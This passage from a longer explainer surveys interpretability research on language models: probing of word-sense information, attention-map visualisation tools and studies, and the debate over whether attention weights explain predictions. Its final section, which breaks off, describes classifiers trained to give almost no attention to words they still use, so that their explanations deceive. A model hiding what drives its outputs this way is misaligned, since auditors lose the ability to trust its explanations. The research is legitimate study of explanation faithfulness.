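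Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. For the static embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in 8 of 10 probe designs, but codelength was shorter for the real tags in all 10. Changing only the random starting point of training could reverse which of ELMo's two layers had the higher accuracy, but their codelengths remained clearly different.

Voita and Titov also tried a second code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe and removes units the probe doesn't need. With vectors from the model's first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags. The rule linking vectors to real parts of speech is therefore simpler, as well as quicker to learn, than the rule for random tags. Codelengths grow with the amount of data, so they can be compared between vectors or tasks only when the number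 of examples is the same.

### The sentence already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a vector R and a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. The model computes R from the sentence S, and the data-processing inequality states that computation can't add information:

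I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

The model computes a word's vector from the sentence, so the vector can't hold more information about the sense of "bank" than the sentence does. If every word in every sentence also gets a different vector, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vector, so the two hold the same information. On this view, a perfect probe shows how far sentences determine word senses, which is a fact about English and not about the model. Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the mutual information between vectors and senses. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also have to memorise words.

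They assumed that the vectors were all different. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of this for decoders. If a model starts from random weights and trains for a finite number of steps, any two different texts give different vectors at the last token with probability 1. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could in principle produce duplicates, but Nikolaou and colleagues found none in billions of comparisons across six models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the vectors at all its positions.

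The proof strengthens the objection because it also covers untrained models. A network with random weights preserves the whole text, so mutual information can't distinguish a model that has learned English from one that has learned nothing. A single vector can still lack part of the sentence. For example, a decoder's vector at "bank" in "the bank of the river" contains nothing about the river.

### Information that is easy to extract

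The usual reply is that what matters is how easily the information can be extracted. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decode them. Decoding adds no mutual information, but it makes the information usable. The paper defines usable information relative to a chosen class of predictors, such as all linear probes. It measures how much the lowest average penalty those predictors can achieve falls when they are given the vector. Computation can increase usable information. For example, a model could turn a sentence in which the sense of "bank" is hard to extract into a vector in which it is easy to extract.

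Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers may have ease of extraction in mind, and they call for a precise definition of it. Their own experiments show why one is needed. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static embeddings, by estimating how much information each contained about parts of speech. BERT's estimate was slightly lower in six of the eleven languages tested. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so they must actually contain at least as much of this information as fastText's. The estimates were lower because the probes had limited data and couldn't extract everything the vectors contained.

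Their best-known result, that BERT holds at most 12% more information than fastText, also depends on what the gain is compared with. In English, the uncertainty about a word's grammatical relation was 4.48 bits. FastText reduced it to 1.00 and BERT to 0.45. The difference of 0.55 bits is 12% of 4.48, but more than half of the 1.00 bits that remained once the word was known. The second comparison is more relevant to a question about meaning in context.

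The reply seems right to me in substance, but it narrows what a probe can establish.

How easily a probe can extract information from a model's vectors depends on the kind of probe and the amount of training data. Linear probes are a reasonable standard for language models, because attention heads and the final output step also begin by multiplying vectors by matrices. But the probe's weights come from training on the labels, and the model's later layers may apply very different weights to the same vectors. Showing that the model uses the information therefore requires experiments that change the vectors.

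A probe can easily extract a property that the model hasn't learned. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. They then reversed the test and tried to predict the network's whole vector from the two numbers. The predictions accounted for about 20% of the variation in the random network, compared with 99% in a suitably trained one.

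The reverse test is too strict for word senses, because a token vector also has to carry grammar, position and predictions about the next word. Another of Kutluozen and colleagues' tests suits word senses better. In that test, which they applied to image models, they trained the probe on one kind of data and tested it on another. For "bank", that could mean training on dictionary examples and testing on news reports.

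### Untrained models and static embeddings

Since an untrained network can do so well, a probe's score on a trained network needs to be compared with its score on an untrained one. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the static embeddings with random ones and repeated several of the edge-probing tasks. The table gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the online codelength in kilobits.

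| Property | Static embeddings | Untrained layers | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% (462) | 95.7% (294) | 97.8% (192) |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9% (175) | 90.3% (106) | 94.0% (74) |
| Semantic role | 81.1% (381) | 84.4% (365) | 91.9% (212) |
| Coreference | 89.9% (60) | 90.7% (65) | 92.9% (51) |

For grammatical relations, the untrained layers provided 9.4 of the 13.1 points that context added, or 72%. Random weights still mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn to use it. For semantic roles (who did what to whom), the untrained layers provided only 31% of the gain in accuracy and 9% of the reduction in bits. Training therefore accounts for most of what context adds about semantic roles, but much less of what it adds about grammatical relations.

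Subtracting the score for static embeddings from the score for contextual vectors can miss some of what context adds. Suppose a probe trained on static embeddings labels only half of the cases correctly, and a probe trained on contextual vectors labels only the other half correctly. Their scores are equal, so the difference is zero. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead trains one probe on the static embedding alone and another on both vectors together, and measures the improvement. In this example, the probe trained on both would label every case correctly.

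Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with fastText is similar to a control task, except that it changes the vectors instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that the two kinds of control are equivalent, in theory and in experiments, as long as the control is random.

### Other cues that predict the label

A label may also correlate with something in the text that has little to do with the property being studied. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, trained probes to separate yes-no questions from questions such as "Who left?" in seven languages. They compared the probes with classifiers that received only weighted counts of the word pieces in each question. In Arabic, the best of these classifiers scored 97.4% and the best probe 85.7%. Arabic often marks yes-no questions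 with a special word, so counting is enough. The probe did better in the other six languages, including English, where it scored 97.3% compared with 83.6%.

A weak baseline can hide this problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether the model's answer to a question was correct. For questions about the period before the model's training cutoff, the probe did better than always guessing the more common outcome. Most of that advantage disappeared when the probe was compared with a classifier that used features of the prompt. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires two controls, one with random labels and one with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the groups being compared.

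For a probe that predicts the sense of "bank", a suitable surface baseline is a classifier that receives a list of the other words in the sentence. If the classifier is as accurate as the probe, the test doesn't rule out that the vector records only nearby words.

A probe can also succeed because the model has memorised particular cases. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), models learned which shape went with each noun in a set. Probes identified the correct shape for these nouns with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 11.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the models did no better than chance when they had to apply the general pattern to new nouns. The probes had found real information, but only about individual pairs of nouns and shapes.

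### How many examples a probe needs

Token vectors often have thousands of coordinates, and a linear probe with more coordinates than training examples can usually fit any labels. A probe trained on 200 sentences with "bank" and vectors of 4,096 numbers would probably get every training sentence right even if the sense labels were random, so only its score on new sentences counts as evidence.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to choose the size of a dataset for comparing two probing set-ups, such as two models. They run a small pilot study, take half of the difference between the two scores as a margin, and calculate how many training examples would keep each probe's accuracy within that margin of the best possible. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and a margin of 5 percentage points, they calculate about 40,000 examples.

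This figure seems to come from a miscalculation. The formula uses the number of possible probes. With 4,097 weights that can each take 2³² values, that is 2³² raised to the power of 4,097, but Zhu and colleagues multiply 2³² by 4,097. With the correct count, the formula requires about 73 million examples. Such guarantees cover the worst case, and real probes need far less data. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the recommended dataset sizes were large enough to detect the differences at least 80% of the time, so their method may be useful as a rule of thumb even though the guarantee doesn't hold.

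A difference in accuracy between two probes can also depend on which examples happen to be in the test set. Zhu and colleagues check for this with McNemar's test, which runs both probes on the same examples and counts only those that exactly one probe gets right. If one probe alone is right on 30 examples and the other alone on 15, the statistic is (30 − 15)²/(30 + 15) = 5. This is above the usual threshold of 3.84, so chance would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. If the counts were 12 and 8, the statistic would be 0.8, and the probes could easily be equally good.

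### Why training might make properties linearly readable

Several papers from 2026 try to explain why linear probes work so often. Part of the answer follows from the model's output step, in which each token's score is the dot product of the last vector, h, and an output vector E for that token. After the softmax, the probabilities of two possible next tokens satisfy

log(p("fish") / p("withdraw")) = (E_fish − E_withdraw) · h

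The right-hand side has the form of a linear probe. If a model correctly predicts "fish" after "She took her rod to the bank to" and "withdraw" after "She took her card to the bank to", a linear probe can separate the two contexts using the vector at the final "to".

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, develops this idea into a general theory, which shows that accurate prediction places tokens that occur in similar contexts close together and bounds the error of a linear probe. The theory assumes a softmax output, accurate predictions, reasonably common tokens and, for most of its results, unlimited training text. The bound also assumes that the evidence for each label is roughly linear in the model's vectors. This last assumption is close to what needs explaining, and nobody has shown that it holds for the senses of "bank". *Concept Component Analysis* (2026)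 reaches a related result by assuming that text arises from discrete hidden concepts, such as tense and topic. The model's vectors are then approximately linear mixtures of the log-probabilities of those concepts.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point instead to the design of the transformer. They prove that if a linear step can read a feature in every context, the information about that feature must lie in the same directions every time. But the proof assumes that the feature is linearly readable, so it can't explain why it is.

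Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output step with a small neural network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%, so a model can hold and use information that a linear probe misses. In some runs the linear probe also succeeded, which shows that a non-linear output step allows the model to encode information in a way a linear probe can't read, but doesn't require it.

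In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed 19 versions of two Pythia decoders saved during training. They tested for 12 properties, including broad meaning classes of nouns and verbs, and scored the probes by selectivity. They also measured how strongly the prediction error depended on the directions each probe had found, compared with random directions and those of a control probe. For 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, this dependence reached its first peak before selectivity rose fastest. This order is consistent with the idea that training to predict the next token makes these properties readable by a probe, but it doesn't prove causation.

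### What a probing study should report

Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, recommend comparing models over a range of probe sizes and, where possible, using vectors of equal length. Together with the problems above, this suggests that a sound claim about word meaning should state:

- the model, layer and token position, and which senses or other labels the probe had to distinguish
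- the type and size of the probe, with results for several sizes
- the score on a control task that matches the most likely shortcut, or the codelength for real and random labels
- the scores of the most common label, static embeddings, an untrained model and a classifier based on surface features
- the number of training and test examples, the uncertainty of the score, and whether the test contained new words and new context clues
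- whether the claim is only that the information is decodable, or also that the model uses it, and what further experiment supports the second claim

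## What attention maps show about how context reaches a word

A probe can show that a model's vector for "bank" contains the riverside sense, but not how the sense got there. Only attention moves information between positions, so any information "bank" receives from "river" must pass through an attention head. Researchers draw a head's attention weights as a map to see which words the head connects.

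### How to draw a map

Take a made-up head in a decoder that processes the words "muddy river bank". At "bank", its matching scores are 3 for "river", 1 for "muddy" and 0 for "bank" itself, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The same calculation at the other two words fills in a grid, with a row for each word that receives information and a column for each word that supplies it:

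| | muddy | river | bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **muddy** | 1.00 | | |
| **river** | 0.27 | 0.73 | |
| **bank** | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The empty cells are later positions, which the mask blocks. Most maps replace the numbers with shading, or with lines between two copies of the text.

Each row has to add up to 1, so a head must assign weight even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. That weight often goes to a token with little meaning (an "attention sink"). *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical study, attributes noisy maps to this constraint, because heads that don't focus on the relevant token must focus on irrelevant ones.

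Each attention head produces its own map, so BERT-large, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each, produces 384 maps for a single text. If the text has 128 tokens, each map has 16,384 cells, and together the maps contain over six million numbers. Someone who searches that many maps for a strong link between "river" and "bank" will probably find one, whether or not it has anything to do with meaning. For example, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows a GPT-2 head that gives most of its weight to the preceding token. That head would link "bank" to "river" in "river bank" just as it would link "bank" to "the" in "the bank".

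### From BertViz to HeadVis

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, a free tool with three views. The first draws one or more heads as lines between two columns of text, with heavier lines for larger weights. The second shows every head in the model as a thumbnail, so users can spot unusual shapes and enlarge them. The third shows the individual numbers in the queries and keys, and how they combine into a weight.

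The third view can show that a head's attention map depends little on the words. In one GPT-2 head, the weights fell steadily with distance, and the queries were nearly the same at every position after the first. A few coordinates seemed to produce most of the pattern.

Vig also gave GPT-2 two texts that begin "The doctor asked the nurse a question" and continue with either "She" or "He". In one head, "She" gave a large weight to "nurse", while "He" gave more to "doctor". A decoder like GPT-2 can't use later words, and the texts are identical up to the pronoun, so the difference must come from the pronoun. GPT-2's continuations followed the same stereotype. Vig suggests that the head may be a source of gender bias, but the map doesn't show that it caused the continuations.

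BertViz shows one text at a time. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots queries and keys from many texts in a shared space to give an overview of what a head tends to match. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that Anthropic released in May 2026 for studying a head over a broad sample of text. They used it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

Attention heads are harder to visualise than neurons. A neuron has one activation per token, so a researcher can list the passages where it is most active and look for a common theme. For a text of 100 tokens, a neuron has 100 activations, while a decoder's attention head has 5,050 weights. A neuron's output also always lies along the same direction and varies only in strength. A head's output depends on the value vectors it draws on, so its attention map shows where information comes from but not what it is.

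HeadVis colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any position, and users can point at a token to see where the weight goes. It also breaks down matching scores and outputs into features, the units that sparse autoencoders and similar networks learn.

One head had three unrelated functions. An earlier study had found that it helps the model keep track of the width of a line of text by linking each line break to a previous one. Over a wider range of text, it also linked the two pieces of years, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head gave strong weights only for 1000 to 1986, so even "links the pieces of years" was too broad a description.

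### Heads that follow grammar and reference

Early studies looked for heads whose maps match the links that linguists draw between words. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT-base. For each word, they treated the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction and checked it against sentences with hand-labelled grammar. They compared the best head for each grammatical relation with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

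| Relation | Example | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article to noun | "the" to "bat" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb | "bat" to "swung" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Subject to verb | "he" to "swung" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "baseball" to "bat" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The attention head that tracks direct objects could matter for word meaning. In "He swung the bat", it would let information from "swung" reach "bat", helping to rule out the animal sense. But no single head handled grammar as a whole, and for some relations the best head was hardly better than always picking the word a fixed number of positions away.

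Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a simple rule-based system.

To measure how much grammatical information the combined attention maps contain, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the weights of every attention head, along with static embeddings of the words. It matched 77% of words to the word they depend on grammatically. A probe that used the static embeddings and the distance between words, but no attention weights, reached 58%.

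These accuracies depend only on which word gets the largest weight, not on how large that weight is. A head that gives 0.12 to the verb and 0.11 to each of eight other words counts as correct, although the verb supplies little of what the head passes on. The accuracies are therefore compatible with a study mentioned in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of this research, in which BERT's weights between related words were close to uniform.

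*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied translation models with 48 attention heads in the encoder. Some heads attended mainly to a neighbouring word, others to a grammatically related word, and one in the first layer to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, that head gave its largest weight to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon word.

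They then trained the models further with a penalty for each head in use, which gradually switched heads off. In one English-Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered translation quality by only 0.15 points on the 100-point BLEU scale. Heads with recognisable functions tended to survive longest. When few heads remained, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations too. The models could adapt during the extra training, so the 38 removed heads may have been useful before it.

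The best attention head in Voita and colleagues' English-Russian model linked nouns to their adjectives correctly 74% of the time, compared with 72% for always choosing the most common position. English adjectives usually come just before their nouns, so a map that connects "lamb" to "marinated" may reflect only word order.

### From "lamb" to "marinated"

Rivière and Trott tested this possibility directly in *Start Making Sense(s)*. They used the nouns from RAW-C, a set of ambiguous words with human relatedness ratings. They left out the verbs because their meaning becomes clear only from later words, which decoders like the Pythia models in the study can't use. That left 504 sentence pairs, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb".

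First, they measured how well each model's vectors matched the human ratings. For every layer, they calculated the share of the variation in the ratings (R²) explained by the cosine distances between the noun's vectors. In its best layer, the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, reached 0.15. The model with 410 million parameters reached 0.524, and the one with 6.9 billion did best, at 0.598. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, did slightly worse. The comparable figure for agreement between people was 0.64.

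Rivière and Trott then looked for attention heads that connect the noun to the word that settles its meaning, which they call the cue. In the 14M model, the second head of layer 3, or head (3,2), gave the cue an average weight of 0.76. The weights that this head and head (3,1) gave the cue rose at about the same point in training as the model's R².

This timing is weak evidence that the heads caused the improvement. Changes in some heads accounted for up to 77% of the variation in performance over training, but the logarithm of the number of training steps accounted for about 85% in the 14M model. Anything else that grew steadily during training would also have correlated with performance.

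Three further tests varied the sentences. The first checked whether a head gave the cue more weight than it usually gives the preceding word. The second put a phrase such as "kind of" between the cue and the noun. The third used a verb or noun as the cue, as in "He swung the bat" and "The pond was drained". The table shows the results for three heads at the end of training.

| Test | Head (3,2), 14M | Head (3,1), 14M | Head (1,14), 410M |
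|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on the cue than on preceding words in general | Yes | No | Yes |
| Still follows the cue after "kind of" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follows both verbs and nouns as cues | No | No | Yes |

In "marinated kind of lamb", head (3,2) gave most of its weight to "of", so it mainly attends to the adjacent word, with some preference for adjectives. Head (3,1) attended to the cue across the gap, but not when the cue was a verb or another noun. Other heads in the 14M model, mostly in layer 6, responded to those cues, but almost none responded to both verbs and nouns.

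In the 410M model, several heads followed the cue in more than one kind of sentence. Rivière and Trott suggest that a larger model has room for heads with more abstract functions. Head (1,14) is in the first layer, where the input is only static embeddings. Its score for "lamb" and "marinated" can depend only on those two words and their positions, so it can't reflect what the rest of the sentence says about the lamb. The head may simply favour informative words over words like "kind" and "of".

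That would still help with ambiguous words, but it would help equally with unambiguous phrases such as "marinated pork". Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads respond to ambiguity in particular. In the 14M model, R² also rose along with the preference for normal word order ("wooden beam" over "beam wooden"), which fits the idea that these heads handle adjectives and nouns in general.

The location of such heads also varies between training runs. In nine other runs of the 14M model, the weight on the cue grew most at about the same stage of training, but the head with the largest weight was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

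### What happens without these heads

To test whether the maps matter, Rivière and Trott set the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys to zero. The head still passes on information, but its attention weights no longer depend on the words. In a second version of the test, they restored the matrices to their values from the first step of training. As controls, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

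In the 14M model, the first method lowered R² in layer 3 by an average of 0.03 more over training for heads (3,1) and (3,2) than for the controls, and the second lowered it by 0.05 more. These differences are substantial for a model whose R² only reached 0.15, and they amount to 21% and 33% of the unaltered model's score.

In the 410M model, Rivière and Trott targeted the six heads that had done best across the tests. The extra loss averaged only 0.001 over all layers and appeared mainly in the first half of the model. There was no measurable effect in layer 24, which matched human ratings best.

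One explanation is redundancy. The 410M model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the 14M model, and other heads may carry the same information from the cue to the noun. Later layers could also supply information that an early head fails to pass on. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) notes that studies often find both specialised heads and heads that a model can lose with little effect on its performance.

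But the effect may also be small because Rivière and Trott chose heads that worked across many kinds of sentence. They acknowledge that these need not be the most important heads for the original sentences, where the cue always comes just before the noun. In those sentences, a head that simply attends to the previous word might carry most of the information from the cue to the noun. Ablating larger and larger groups of heads, including previous-word heads, would help distinguish the two explanations.

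In the 14M model, disrupting the heads clearly made the distances between the vectors for different uses of "lamb" less like human judgments, so the heads help to build those differences. The experiment didn't measure whether the model's predictions also changed, so it doesn't show that the model uses those differences to make predictions.

### Copying a word or its meaning

Once a word's vector holds a meaning, other heads can carry that meaning to later positions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studies this in four decoders with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. It starts from induction heads, which help a model repeat text. If "river bank" appeared earlier and "river" appears again, an induction head gives a large weight to the earlier "bank" and makes "bank" more likely as the next token.

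Feucht and colleagues found a second kind of induction head, the concept induction head, which copies whole words. Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model was about to repeat the word, token induction heads gave most weight to "window", the next token to copy, while concept induction heads gave most weight to "ane", the last piece. This fits the evidence from probes that a decoder gathers the meaning of a split word at its final token.

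They didn't pick out these heads from their maps, however. They used activation patching, which copies part of one run into another:

1. Give the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), then repeat the sequence up to "w".
2. Run the model again with different random tokens in the first half, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Copy one head's output from the first run into the second, at the position just before the final "w".
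4. Measure how much more likely "ax" becomes at the next position.

A head that raises the probability of "ax" carries information about more than the next token, "w". For token induction heads, the procedure replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

The maps predicted these effects only moderately. In Llama-2-7b, the weight on the next token correlated at 0.63 with a head's effect on copying tokens, and the weight on the end of a word correlated at 0.44 with the head's effect on copying words. The weights therefore account for about 40% and 19% of the variation in these effects. They already included a correction for the length of each value vector, since a large weight on a very short vector moves little information.

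Ablation separated the two kinds of head more clearly. Feucht and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over unrelated text and asked the models to continue lists of words. In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

| Task | Without concept induction heads | Without token induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translate words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Little change |
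| Copy nonsense tokens | Little change | Much worse |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |

The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either kind of head can copy them. With 32 token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. For example, it changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines".

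The separation was less clear in other models. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token induction heads also hurt performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that this model was trained much less than the others, so the two functions may not have fully separated.

They also copied the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian to one that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The heads seem to carry a meaning that the model can express in several languages. In Llama-2-7b, the effect was strongest when they copied the outputs of about 80 heads at once.

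None of this shows how a model chooses between the senses of an ambiguous word. Researchers could extend this work by copying these outputs from a sentence about a river bank into a translation prompt and checking whether the model produces the French "rive" (riverside) or "banque" (financial institution).

### Vary the sentence before trusting the map

An attention map suggests a hypothesis about what a head does, which researchers can test by changing the sentence. If a head connects "bank" to "river", they could move "river" further away, replace it with "stream" or an unrelated word such as "old", or use a verb such as "fished" as the cue instead. A head that responds to meaning should attend to "stream" but not to "old", whereas a head that attends to the previous word will attend to either.

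*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes an attention head that gave a large weight to the word "unknown". The weight disappeared when the word was replaced with "sad" or "cannot" but returned with the Chinese translation of "unknown", so the head seems to respond to the word's meaning and not just its spelling.

Changing single words is not enough to show a head's full function if all the sentences come from the same task. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had linked to choosing answers in multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, none of the examples that produced the strongest responses in the head were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to have the broader function of finding earlier content that the model was about to repeat.

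A map can also mislead because it labels each position with its original token, even though the vector there may already contain information from other positions. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had moved information about Zambia to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head tends to connect places that don't belong together. The map alone doesn't show this, so the weight looks like noise.

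Luger and colleagues checked this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other countries. With "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The median for 51 other African countries was 0.27, still far below the original 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original weight. In "She rowed down the river to the bank", an early head could likewise move information from "river" to the second "the", and a later head could then move it to "bank". The later head's map would show only a strong link between "bank" and "the".

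## Whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour

Suppose a head at "bank" gives "river" a weight of 0.84, and the model then writes about fishing. The attention map shows only where that one head took its information from, not whether the information led the model to write about fishing. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights can explain a model's behaviour.

A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible one only has to convince people. An attention map with a thick line from "bank" to "river" is plausible, but it may not be faithful.

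### Different weights, same prediction

The dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which mainly tested recurrent networks called BiLSTMs. A BiLSTM processes a text one word at a time, once forwards and once backwards, keeping a running summary as it goes. The vector it produces for each word therefore also depends on the surrounding words. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, with one weight per word, and the network makes its prediction from that average.

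If the weights explain the prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures. One is the gradient, which is how much the output would change with a tiny change in a word's input. Another is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention weight and by each of these measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the two rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

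For the BiLSTMs, the average τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task. Gradients and deletions generally agreed with each other much better than either did with the weights. In a simpler network, where each word's vector depended on that word alone, the average τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that the weights become misleading when each position also holds information from other words.

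Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and changed the weights. For one negative film review, the BiLSTM gave a large weight to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Different weights that favoured "was" led to the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across their tasks, Jain and Wallace could often find weights that differed almost as much as possible from the originals but kept the output within a small margin (0.01 for classification).

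The main exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital notes. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes reveal the diagnosis, so the network has to attend to them.

### Removing words until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, removing the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4. They repeated this with the next largest weight until the decision changed. If the weights rank the vectors well, the decision should change after few removals.

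Removing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but the decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. When Serrano and Smith removed several weights, removing them in order of gradient often changed the decision after fewer removals than removing them in order of size. In every model whose word vectors included context, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

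Classifiers with recurrent layers often kept their decision until most of the attention weights were removed. If a recurrent layer has spread the information that a review is negative across a hundred positions, ninety still carry it after the ten with the largest weights are removed. Classifiers that mixed only a few neighbouring words changed their decision after fewer removals, and those with no mixing needed the fewest. Without mixing, ranking words by attention weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result for their simpler network.

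### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. The average review in one dataset has 179 weights, so it is not very surprising that some other combination of them gives the same single number.

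They proposed four tests:

1. Give every word the same weight. If the classifier does just as well, its attention layer has little to explain.
2. Train the same network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. Give the weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own, and see whether they help.
4. Train a whole network to make the same predictions as the original with weights that are as different as possible.

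In the first test, equal weights barely affected the classification of news articles (0.960 compared with 0.964 on one dataset), so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks. The table gives the scores (F1, from 0 to 1) for the other four tasks in the first and third tests. The "adversary" is the network from the fourth test.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
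|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's attention weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, and on three they helped far more than the adversary's weights did. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention weights contain some real information about which words matter.

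The simple network may also have improved because the weights contained information about the BiLSTM's verdict. The BiLSTM processes the whole text before it sets the weights, so it could give more weight to favourable words in reviews it had judged positive. The simple network would then do better without learning which words had led to that judgment. The adversary's poor results show that weights from an accurate network don't automatically help, but they don't rule out this explanation for the BiLSTM's weights.

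The second test showed that some of the variation Jain and Wallace had found was normal between training runs. Retraining the network could produce quite different weights for patients without diabetes, but the weights for single review sentences were surprisingly stable.

The fourth test partly supported Jain and Wallace. On whole film reviews, an adversary with clearly different attention weights performed as well as the original model, scoring 0.906. But its weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that such networks should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation of a prediction.

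They argue more broadly that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. A review that calls a film both "boring" and "a waste of time" gives two good reasons for a negative verdict, and citing either would be fair. This is a good reply to the demand for a unique explanation, but it doesn't justify treating the weight on "was" as an explanation, because nobody would call that word a reason to dislike a film. The model can use the vector at that position because it already contains information from the rest of the review, so highlighting "was" misidentifies the source of that information even though the weight is calculated correctly.

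### Networks trained to hide what they use

A small weight can be misleading too. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to give almost no weight to words that they still used. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

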